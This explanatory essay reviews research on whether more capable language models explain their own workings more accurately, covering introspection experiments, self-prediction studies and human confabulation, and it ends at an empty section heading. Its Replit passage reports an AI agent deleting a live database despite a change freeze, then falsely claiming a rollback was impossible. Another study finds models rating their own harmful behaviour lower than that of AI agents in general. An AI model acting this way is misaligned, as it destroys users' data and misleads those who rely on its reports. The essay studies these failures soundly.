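# Do more intelligent AI models explain their own operations more reliably?

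## What a language model can and cannot observe about itself

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. People often ask models why they gave an answer, how they reached it, what tools they have, or whether they really ran the tests. A statement a model makes about itself is a self-report, and a self-report about why or how it produced an output is a self-explanation. Users use self-reports to decide whether to trust an answer, and developers use them to look for faults. Models have become much better at mathematics, programming and most other tasks. Whether their self-reports have also become more accurate depends partly on what information they can draw on when someone asks.

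### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it did not understand how models do most of the things they do. That same month, its researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which compared a model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 with a partial picture of the computation it had used. The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024.

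The network computed the sum along two paths at once. One path estimated the total, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other computed only the exact last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Combining the estimate with the last digit gives 95.

The researchers then asked the model for the sum in a chat, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had worked this out, Claude replied that it had added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the chat version as well and found the same internal paths behind the 95, so the model had not switched to the schoolbook method. Its account is partly right, since the network does look up 6 plus 9, but the paths that the researchers describe use the rough estimate instead of a carrying step.

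Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two kinds of learning. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to do them through the automatic adjustment of its internal numbers, for which nobody wrote an explanation. Their method examines a simplified stand-in for the real network, and it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One sum in one small model proves that a model can give a correct answer and a false account of how it got there, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

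### How earlier computation reaches later words

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the text so far, the network keeps a long list of numbers. At first, the list encodes little more than which token it is. Dozens of layers then process the list in turn, each adding to its numbers. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The weights, by contrast, are fixed numbers, set in training, that determine what each layer does. After the last layer, the network converts the list for the last token into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software outside the network turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

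Attention is the part of each layer that moves information between positions. Every position produces a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. The network compares the current position's query with each earlier position's key, and the better the match, the more of the earlier position's value it copies into the current one. Keys and values do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a cache.

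When Claude reports that it "carried the 1", the network can use stored results from the positions where it worked out the sum, as well as the characters "95" on the page. This access is limited because each layer reads only what earlier positions held at that same depth. Results that appeared in late layers of the earlier computation are therefore available only in late layers of the later one, with few layers left to use them. The top layer's output survives only as the token that the software picked.

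Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, showed that a model can use this route. They added the activation pattern for a concept, such as love or death, to the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but only while it was building its cache for the first turn of a conversation. They then removed the pattern and asked, in the second turn, whether a concept had been there. When the prompt included a document explaining how such access might work, the model's probability of answering yes was 0.8% without an added pattern and 39.9% with one. The text was the same in both cases, so the difference could not have come from reading it.

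A language model's architecture gives it some access to information about the process behind its predictions, though the model may not have learned to use it. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that models explain themselves without any such access. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations of one sentence out of nine and asked the model OLMo 3 32B which one it was. Early in training, a simple classifier reading the activations found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, one in nine. By the end of the model's basic training, its answers were right 89.6% of the time. Even networks with random weights carried a detectable trace of the disturbance to later tokens, which shows that the trace does not depend on training.

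Most of what a network computes may never be expressed in words. The 2026 Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* isolates the part of a model's activations that makes it more likely to say particular words, either immediately or later. About 25 of these word patterns are active at a time, and they account for no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. The technique only detects concepts that have a one-token name, so it probably misses some. In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. As with 36 and 59, it did the task correctly but gave a false report about it.

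### What a self-report can draw on, and what lies out of reach

A model answering a question about itself can draw on three sources: the visible text, including its own earlier words; stored activations, within the limits above; and facts about itself that it learned in training, such as that it is a language model made by a certain company. The last source can easily be out of date, because most of the writing about AI that a new model learns from describes older models.

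Much else never enters the network:

- The weights shape every activation, but no layer receives them as input. A model cannot look one up.
- Sampling settings act after the last layer. The best known is temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. The software divides each score z by the temperature T, so that a token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T).
- Events on the server, such as a retry or a change of machine, leave no mark unless somebody writes them into the text.
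- When a service trims a long conversation, the model loses the deleted text and the stored activations that went with it.
- A model that hands work to other AI agents sees the messages they send back and nothing of their internal computation.

In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova discusses the philosopher Jonathan Birch's observation that each step of a conversation is a separate processing event, possibly in a different data centre, with the chat history serving as an external memory. This is less of a handicap than it sounds, because a new machine can rebuild the cached activations almost exactly by applying the same weights to the same text.

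Temperature is the setting that researchers have tested most directly. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered high when asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting, so they were judging the style of the text. In a second study, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did when shown the same prompt and sentence, and none beat chance. A model could in principle do better by comparing the tokens in the text with the probabilities it had given them, but these four showed no sign of doing so.

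### Four kinds of self-report

The questions people put to models differ in which of these sources could supply a true answer.

| What the model reports | Example | Where a true answer could come from |
|---|---|---|
| The reason for a decision | "I turned the application down because of the applicant's income" | Stored activations from when the model decided |
| An internal state | "I am unsure about this date" | Stored activations |
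| An action or tool call | "I ran the tests and they passed" | The record of the session |
| Its tools and abilities | "I can search the web" | The tool list in the prompt, and facts learned in training |

An agent, a model that works over many steps using tools such as file readers and code runners, needs no special self-knowledge to report its actions. Its transcript is the full record of its messages, tool calls and results. If the agent never ran the tests, the transcript contains no test run, and the agent can check this as well as anyone else can, as long as nobody has trimmed the transcript. Poor access to its own workings therefore does not explain a false report of its actions, though it might explain a false report of its reasons or internal states.

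### Plausible, faithful, and true for the right reason

An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to a person, and faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the output. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that developers have been making explanations more plausible to meet demand for friendly interfaces, possibly making them less faithful. Claude's account of how it did the addition is plausible but largely unfaithful. It is a confabulation, a sincere-sounding but false account made up to fit what happened. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) points out that such explanations are hard to catch, because a convincing wrong explanation raises people's confidence in the model and researchers usually can't observe the real process directly to check it.

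Claude explained its sum after giving the answer, but many current models write a step-by-step reasoning trace first. The model then uses this trace when generating its answer, so the trace can help cause the answer it describes, but it can also omit other causes.

A self-report can be true for the wrong reason. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out four criteria for distinguishing such reports from introspection. The first is accuracy. The second is grounding, which means that the report would have changed if the internal state had been different. A model that calls itself a transformer only because it was trained to say so is accurate but ungrounded. The third is internality, which means that the internal state must not influence the report through the model's own written output. A model that rereads its strange replies and concludes that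 somebody has tampered with it fails this criterion, even if the conclusion is correct. The fourth is that the model must internally represent the state as a state, rather than merely have an impulse to say the word. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments support this last criterion only indirectly.

One reply can be partly based on a model's internal state and partly invented. Lindsey inserted a random word, "bread", into Claude's response and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the concept of bread to the activations from before the word appeared, Claude accepted the word as its own. Adding the concept afterwards had no such effect, so the claim of intent depended on stored activations. But Claude also invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

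Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as introspection. Philosophers have traditionally tied the word to privileged access, a way of knowing one's own mind that other people lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of knowing that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, drop that requirement. They count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. Song and colleagues object that a patient who reads a thermometer and reports a fever would then be introspecting. They require a process more reliable than any that an outsider could run with the same amount of computation or less.

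In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested privileged access by training one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. Lindsey would call this self-modelling, since it concerns what a model would do and not its current state. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this result with a study in which models' judgements of grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities, and calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

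Zakharova would not apply the word to today's models at all, partly because their self-reports rest on public text that another system could use equally well. This fairly describes the temperature reports, but not the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, in which the answer changed while the text stayed the same. For judging accuracy, the useful part of these definitions is the requirement that a report on an internal state depend on that state, and not only on the visible text or learned facts.

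### What "more intelligent" and "more reliable" would mean

The comparison requires measures of both capability and the reliability of self-explanation. Capability, or how well a model does at tasks in general, can be estimated roughly from its number of weights or its scores on benchmark tests, but these do not always agree. Lindsey lists nine Claude models by release date and notes that the order largely tracks capability, except that the older Opus 3 beats some later models in certain areas. The models also differ in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so a difference between two of them may not come from intelligence.

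Testing whether a model can reliably detect changes to its activations requires counting false alarms, because a model that always answers yes would be right about every real change even if it could not detect any. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) therefore includes sham runs, in which nothing is changed, and scores the gap between the hit rate H (yes after a real change) and the false-alarm rate F (yes after a sham). A standard measure of this gap is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a rate into units of the normal curve. If a model always answers yes, H equals F and d′ is zero. The paper also compares the model's reports with the guesses of an observer that sees only the visible output, because reports no more accurate than those guesses are not evidence of inside knowledge. The result also depends on which response is scored. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, gave the same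 yes-or-no answer on every trial, so its answers carried no information, but its stated confidence fell when there had been a real change.

For everyday self-reports two error rates matter, and they can move in different directions. One is the share of all self-reports that are false. The other is the share that are false when something has gone wrong, say a failed test or a skipped step. If w is the fraction of cases in which something goes wrong, then:

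overall false rate = w × (false rate when something went wrong) + (1 − w) × (false rate when nothing did)

A more capable model usually fails less often, which makes w smaller. If false reports occur mostly when the model fails, a smaller w lowers the overall rate of false reports, even if the model is no more likely than its predecessor to report a failure when one occurs. The overall rate is useful for deciding whether to believe a routine report, but someone who relies on the model to report its failures needs the rate of false reports among failures. That rate gets harder to estimate as models improve, because there are fewer failures to count.

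## The view that more capable models explain themselves better

Language models have improved at nearly every task that researchers measure. Explaining themselves seems like another task, so the simplest expectation is that their explanations will also become more accurate. Some philosophers and AI researchers defend versions of this view, though they disagree about how much greater capability alone can improve self-explanation.

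### The argument from capability

A model might turn down a loan application and explain that the applicant's income was too low. To explain this faithfully, it needs some representation of how it makes such decisions, which may differ from how banks make them. It needs concepts fine enough to separate income from things that correlate with it, such as postcode. It also needs to work out what it would have decided if the income had been higher, because blaming the income implies that a higher one could have changed the outcome.

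The argument from capability holds that models should explain themselves more reliably as their general ability improves. A model that represents the world better should also represent itself better, since it is part of the world. A more capable model also draws finer distinctions. Finally, predicting one's own behaviour is a kind of prediction, which language models learn to do from the start.

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Introspective Machines*, take this further than most. They propose that models' processing power and pattern recognition may give them a more sophisticated theory of mind than people have, meaning a better understanding of how mental states lead to behaviour. Models might then be more reliable introspectors than humans. Cappelen and Dever reject five objections:

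- Training data offers no direct route to self-knowledge.
- A model's knowledge is static, while mental states change.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers, distorts its self-reports.
- Models themselves deny having inner experience.
- Models only mimic language, without understanding it.

The objections about training data and static knowledge have weakened since 2024. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues changed a model's stored activations, its answers changed too, so a model has at least one source of information about itself that is neither static nor learned from text. The objection about reinforcement learning is harder to dismiss, because a more capable model is also better at producing whatever explanation earns the reward. The positive argument also has a gap, because a model with an excellent theory of minds could still be wrong about itself, just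 as a psychologist who understands how people choose can be wrong about her own choices.

*Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2026) bases its case for self-explanation more on a model's access to itself than on its intelligence. A model works directly with its own activations, while an outside explainer has only the data it is given. The model can also reuse its existing ability to understand language, while an outside explainer must first learn to translate the model's activations. Li expects skills to combine, so that a model that can reason and interpret itself could answer questions about itself that it was never trained to answer. In her example, a medical model that shifts its diagnosis towards the user's guess would report that the guess had influenced it. But she doubts that scaling up ordinary training will produce every such skill, and expects some, such as locating the circuit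 behind an answer, to need separate training.

Lindsey offers the most direct evidence that introspection improves with capability. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine models he tested, generally did best in his experiments on internal states. He infers that general intelligence helps introspection, and that introspection may develop further as models improve. The results are weak evidence for a general law, since he tested only nine models and the top two are closely related. He also found that post-training had a strong influence and that the trends across models were complex.

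### A model predicts its own answers

A model's skill at predicting its own behaviour is the easiest part of the argument to test. *Looking Inward*, first posted in October 2024, reports the experiment that most later work builds on or disputes. Models had to answer questions about their own behaviour without writing out any reasoning. One such question was: if you had to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji", what would be the second character of your response? If the model continues the list with "Togo" when asked directly in a separate conversation, the right prediction is "o". Other questions asked whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options, or whether its next number in a sequence would be even.

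At first the models did badly. GPT-4o scored 32.6%, about what it would have scored by always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, drawn from six datasets, and tested it on six other datasets. GPT-4o's score rose to 49.4%.

To compare self-prediction with prediction by another model, the researchers trained GPT-4o on the behaviour of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and Llama on the behaviour of GPT-4o. Llama correctly predicted its own answers 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, correctly predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o correctly predicted its own answers 49.4% of the time, while Llama correctly predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. With more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2%, still below Llama's accuracy on itself, with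 little gain after 10,000 examples.

The trained models also predicted how likely their various answers were. Suppose a model asked to name an animal picks "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfect forecast would give "a" a 70% chance of being the second letter. On an animal-naming task, training Llama on its own behaviour cut the average error of such forecasts from 23.0 to 8.7, while the other model, also trained on Llama's behaviour, only reached 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, not these probabilities.

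In a further test, the researchers changed the behaviour of the self-trained GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If the model had been repeating a memorised description of itself, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

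*Looking Inward* also reports failures. Models could not predict properties of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They could not tell whether their answers would be biased towards an opinion. The training did not consistently improve their performance on other tests of self-knowledge, including one in which copies of the same model had to coordinate.

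These results only partly support the argument from capability. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, predicted itself just 0.8 percentage points more accurately than an outsider did, which fits the idea that self-prediction requires some minimum ability. But GPT-4o predicted itself hardly better than Llama predicted itself, and it predicted Llama less accurately than Llama did, despite its greater general ability.

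### Why similarity can look like self-knowledge

Suppose a model predicts another model's answer by working out its own answer and reporting that. Its predictions will be accurate only for models that answer as it does, and most accurate for itself, because no other model resembles it as closely. That advantage would not show that the model has special access to its own workings, since a near-copy could predict it equally well.

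Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test around this problem. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure uses the probabilities the model assigns to the sentences S₁ and S₂:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

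The other measure, ΔMeta, compares the log probabilities of the model's possible replies when it is asked which sentence is better English, or whether each is acceptable. If model A has privileged access, its ΔMeta should track its own ΔDirect more closely than it tracks the ΔDirect of a very similar model B.

The study covered 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some were near-twins that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. A model's statements about grammar matched its own probabilities no better than they matched a near-twin's. Even within a single model, the correlation was weak, never above 0.25. Statements and probabilities matched better between more similar models, but coming from the same model gave no further improvement. Song and colleagues got the same result when models had to choose the likelier next word, including in nonsense sentences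 that had no right answer for models to agree on.

Models with at least 70 billion parameters judged grammar more accurately when asked about it than their sentence probabilities would suggest, while smaller models judged it less accurately. But the large models were no better at reporting their own probabilities, and they showed no privileged access when the researchers analysed them separately.

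This doesn't refute *Looking Inward*, because Song and colleagues tested models that had not been trained to predict themselves, and the models in *Looking Inward* were also poor at this before training. But *Looking Inward* did not control for similarity, which might explain the advantage it found. A later study, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), found no advantage even with training. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each model judged claims about the other as well as the other judged claims about itself. Both models are small, so the result doesn't settle whether frontier models have an advantage.

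Agreement between models can also hide self-knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict from activations whether a model would answer a question correctly. Across all questions, the model's own activations were generally no more useful than another model's. But the three main models studied, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so one model's activations could help predict whether another would be correct. On questions that only one of the two models being compared got right, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. This shows that a model's activations can hold some information about its own correctness that another model's don't. Because a separate classifier read the activations, it doesn't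 show whether the model can report that information.

### Running a computation without observing it

*Looking Inward* suggests that its models predicted themselves by simulation. To predict the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", a model would internally arrive at "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". This would help explain the failures on long outputs. A model can compute its next word in one pass through the network, but the name of a story's main character may depend on many words it hasn't written yet.

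A commenter on the LessWrong post *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* suspected an even simpler explanation, that training had taught the models to ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and just answer the question. The reply was that a model could still learn something true about itself this way, as people can learn about their own values by imagining that they face the trolley problem, in which they must decide whether to pull a lever that sacrifices one person to save several. This is a fair point about what a model would do, but it helps less with why, since someone who imagines pulling the lever learns that they would pull it but may still be wrong about their reasons.

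*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes this distinction precise by requiring both privileged access and second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations. Any computer program uses the values in its memory, but only some can obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A model that labels a film review as negative uses its internal representation of the review's tone, and nobody calls that introspection. By this standard, self-simulation can meet the privileged-access requirement without any self-observation. Lindsey classes such results as self-modelling and likewise attributes them to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, which need not involve awareness of its own processing.

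Simulation could still improve explanations. If the loan model reran its decision with a higher income and then with a different postcode, the results would show which change affected the decision, and the model wouldn't need access to its own internal workings. More capable models might run such checks more accurately, but a model can also produce a fluent explanation without running them.

### Whether newer and stronger models do better

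*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) tested self-prediction without fine-tuning. In one task, the model had to predict a specified word among the first ten of its reply to a prompt. In another, it had to predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length. In a third, it had to identify which of five versions of a question had produced its answer. In a fourth, it had to write clues from which a fresh copy of itself could guess a secret word. Models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), but the comparison did not control for similarity.

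Scores on the two prediction tasks do not rise with release date or size:

| Model | Predicting a word of its reply | Predicting its choice in a dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.4% | 70.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57.0% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.6% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.8% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.0% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 42.6% | 64.0% |
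| Hermes 4 405B | 38.2% | 54.1% |

Llama 3.3 70B scored highest on both tasks, and Hermes 4, with almost six times as many parameters, scored lowest on both. Across three successive generations of Google's Gemini Flash, scores rose and then fell on one task, and fell and then rose on the other.

Naphade and colleagues do report a striking result for the newer GPT-5.2. Let p be the model's probabilities of choosing each side of a dilemma after reasoning, p* its probabilities when it answers at once, and p′ its prediction, made without reasoning, of what it would choose after reasoning. The prediction came closer to the reasoned choice than the immediate answer did:

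KL(p‖p′) < KL(p‖p*)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The researchers take this result as proof that models have hidden access to their long-term behaviour. But the question may simply have made the model consider the dilemma more carefully. The researchers' own analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, gives this explanation some support. When asked to predict its own behaviour, Qwen3-32B spread its attention more widely over the text of the dilemma, which the researchers conjecture leads to a broader analysis.

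Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested models through their behavior rather than their self-reports, adapting experiments in which animals may skip a trial when unsure. In his Delegate Game, a model either answers a hard question or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. A model with a usable sense of its own confidence should delegate the questions it would get wrong. After controlling for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and length, Ackerman found a partial correlation of at most 0.3 (1 would be perfect) between the models' choices and whether they had answered correctly before. The correlation between their choices and how evenly they had spread their probabilities over the possible answers reached nearly 0.5.

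More recent models did better, significantly so on three of the four question sets. This is the clearest support for the argument from capability among the behavioural tests, but there are exceptions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, two of the strongest models, did poorly. GPT-5 had an especially strong bias against delegating, which Ackerman attributes to post-training. Only the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its two-member team more accurate than the better member would have been alone.

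In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, the model learns that its earlier answer was wrong, without seeing that answer, and must give a different one. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Newer and larger models again tended to do better, though the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Some seemed to succeed by using a cruder strategy, such as answering more randomly. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check against such strategies on both question sets. GPT-4o Mini is a small model, so its success suggests that something in OpenAI's post-training mattered more than size. Models that did well in one game did not always do well in the other, and Ackerman concludes that judging one's confidence and predicting one's answer are separate skills.

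Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested another kind of self-prediction. They had models estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. This skill improved with general capability in the Claude family, though from a low starting point, but not in the Llama or GPT families. On longer tasks with many tool calls, Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

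Barkan and colleagues also offered models a series of contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. Each model could do half of the tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its losses to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, but it got no better at telling which tasks it could do.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), the largest and most recent comparison, measured how often models showed particular behaviours across nine evaluations, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user pushed back. The models then had to predict these rates. When they saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no correlation with their behaviour (0.04). Seeing the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking how "capable AI agents in general" would behave worked just as well (0.28). The average of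 other models' predictions about themselves did better still (0.35). Asking models about themselves mainly made their predictions more flattering. They predicted rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

The study included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro alongside six smaller models. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the frontier models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than the smaller models' (difference 0.02, 95% interval −0.12 to 0.17), though a modest improvement remains possible. When shown the exact questions, the frontier models predicted smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. This is the gap in Cappelen and Dever's argument, because a better theory of how AI systems behave need not include better knowledge of the particular model answering.

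Blandfort and Pawar suggest why single answers might be easier for a model to predict than its general tendencies. A model computes a single answer when it responds to a prompt, so that information is available to report. Its weights determine how often it would give in to pressure over hundreds of conversations, but no single run of the network contains that number.

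## The view that intelligence does not bring accurate self-observation

Sceptics expect more capable models to give better-sounding explanations of themselves, but see no reason why these should be more accurate. In their view, explaining well and observing oneself are separate skills, and ordinary training mostly teaches the skill of explaining. Their argument has four steps:

1. Models learn to explain from explanations that people wrote, mostly about people's own reasons or about the world.
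2. Training rewards explanations that resemble those or that please a human rater. It seldom checks them against the computation that produced the answer.
3. A more capable model is better at whatever training rewards, so it gets better at telling a story that fits its answer.
4. Telling a fitting story doesn't require self-observation, so a model can improve greatly at storytelling while observing itself no better than before.

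Suppose a model turns down a loan application because of the applicant's postcode. Its training text probably included many refusal letters, most of them citing low income or existing debts, and it can write a convincing letter of that kind without access to what caused its decision. A more capable model would tailor the letter more closely to the application, which would make the false reason harder to doubt.

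### What training rewards

The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* considers whether introspection would help a model at each stage of its training. During basic training, the model predicts text written by people and sometimes by other models. Understanding human authors helps with this much more than understanding its own activations does. Later, people compare several of the model's responses, and training shifts it towards the kind they prefer, so it mainly needs to know what users like. The essay grants that a model could use a sense of its own uncertainty to avoid false statements, but argues that this takes something much simpler than a general ability to introspect.

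Developers also train models on problems whose solutions software can check, such as programs and mathematical proofs. A model might benefit from noticing that its approach is failing, but it can often do so by rereading its own text, just as it can find mistakes in a stranger's draft. The software checks only whether the program works or the proof holds, so a model that solves the problem and then misdescribes how it did so is not penalized.

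Even a model that could introspect might not put what it found into words. In the essay's example, a model predicts how a Reddit user will finish the sentence "When I try to examine my visual perception, I". The right continuation depends on the user's experience, not on the model's own states. Most first-person text in training is like this, so training does little to make the model connect the word "I" with itself. This argument is less convincing for the later stages of training, when the model trains on text it wrote as an assistant.

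The essay's most useful point is that skills of self-observation may be narrow. Developers could probably train a model to count how often two neighbouring positions in its text had identical activations. This training would shape some of the network's attention heads, which fetch information from earlier positions, to detect those matches, but the heads wouldn't automatically detect what the model needs to explain a loan decision. Success at one kind of self-report is therefore weak evidence about other kinds.

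### Sarkar's case that models cannot explain themselves

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, the Microsoft researcher Sarkar (2024) makes the stronger claim that the "explanations" models give of their own answers are not explanations at all. When a user asks a model to explain an answer, the software runs the model again to predict more text. A true account of how the model produced an answer would draw on the training data, weights or activations involved. Sarkar concludes that if the model can't consult any of these while it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them.

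Sarkar argues that asking for an answer and an explanation in one prompt doesn't solve the problem. The request may lead the model to give a better-justified answer, but the explanation still has no basis in the mechanism. He calls such statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they claim to describe. They can still be true, and he thinks they can help users think critically about an answer. He proposes that a chatbot asked to explain itself should first say that it can't, then offer arguments for and against its answer.

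Sarkar's main example of the harm is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and that legal databases contained them. That reply was a false claim about the world, not about the model's computation, so the example doesn't test self-observation directly. It does show that people can mistake a model's account of its own answer for a check on that answer, although the same process produces both.

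### Replit's deleted database and Grok's suspension

In two incidents in the summer of 2025, models gave confident accounts of events they had been part of. In July, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on changes. In posts reproduced by the news site LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. But the rollback worked. According to the broadcaster NDTV, Replit's chief executive said the tool had backups that users could restore with one click.

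The false claim about the rollback concerned Replit's software, which the agent might have checked by reading the documentation or trying the function, so poor self-observation doesn't explain it. The agent's account of its motives fits the sceptics' argument better. Fortune reported that the agent admitted to "panicking in response to empty queries", which is the kind of reason a person might give after deleting a database. The agent may have borrowed it from human explanations, but nobody compared its account with its activations, so the incident doesn't show whether anything inside the model resembled panic.

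In August 2025, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and gave no official reason. AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) reported that Grok gave users several explanations when they asked why. These included technical bugs, X's rules on hateful conduct, wrong answers that users had flagged, and Grok's own statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. Grok also told an AFP reporter that an update in July had loosened its filters. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok didn't know the reason for it.

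X's decision happened outside Grok's neural network, so Grok couldn't have discovered the reason by observing itself, however intelligent it was. It needed that information from a person or a reliable source. But a more capable model might be better at recognising that it lacks such information. In one reply, which NDTV quoted, Grok stated that the official details were unclear. Both incidents became news because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often models give false accounts or whether more capable models do so less often.

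### How people misreport the causes of their choices

Psychologists found a similar gap between explanation and self-observation in people decades earlier. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the researchers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

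In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning a related pair doubled the average frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students still remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third of students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. But for some answers nobody reported an effect, and for others many more students reported one than the pairs had probably influenced.

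Nisbett and Wilson propose that when people are asked for their reasons, they judge which causes seem plausible, using theories they mostly share with the people around them, rather than consulting a memory of how they decided. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file and rate her on four qualities. The researchers varied five details, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then reported how much each detail had influenced each rating. Other women, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would influence them.

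| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likeability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers' reports closely matched the outsiders' guesses, whether or not the reports were accurate. Readers correctly identified what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, apparently because those influences matched common beliefs about what makes someone seem intelligent. The outsiders were just as accurate (0.98), so the readers' reports are no evidence of inside knowledge. Song and colleagues later applied the same kind of test to language models.

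Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several limits. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. The influences they studied may have been only part of the cause, so people who gave other reasons may often have been partly right. Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Nisbett and Wilson also asked their questions seconds or minutes after the decision, and they accept that people might do better if interrupted midway and told to pay attention to their thinking. Their best-known opponents were the psychologists Ericsson and Simon. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* (Hurlburt, 1990) treats this debate as typical of the polarised positions on introspection.

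### Whether intelligence reduces the bias blind spot

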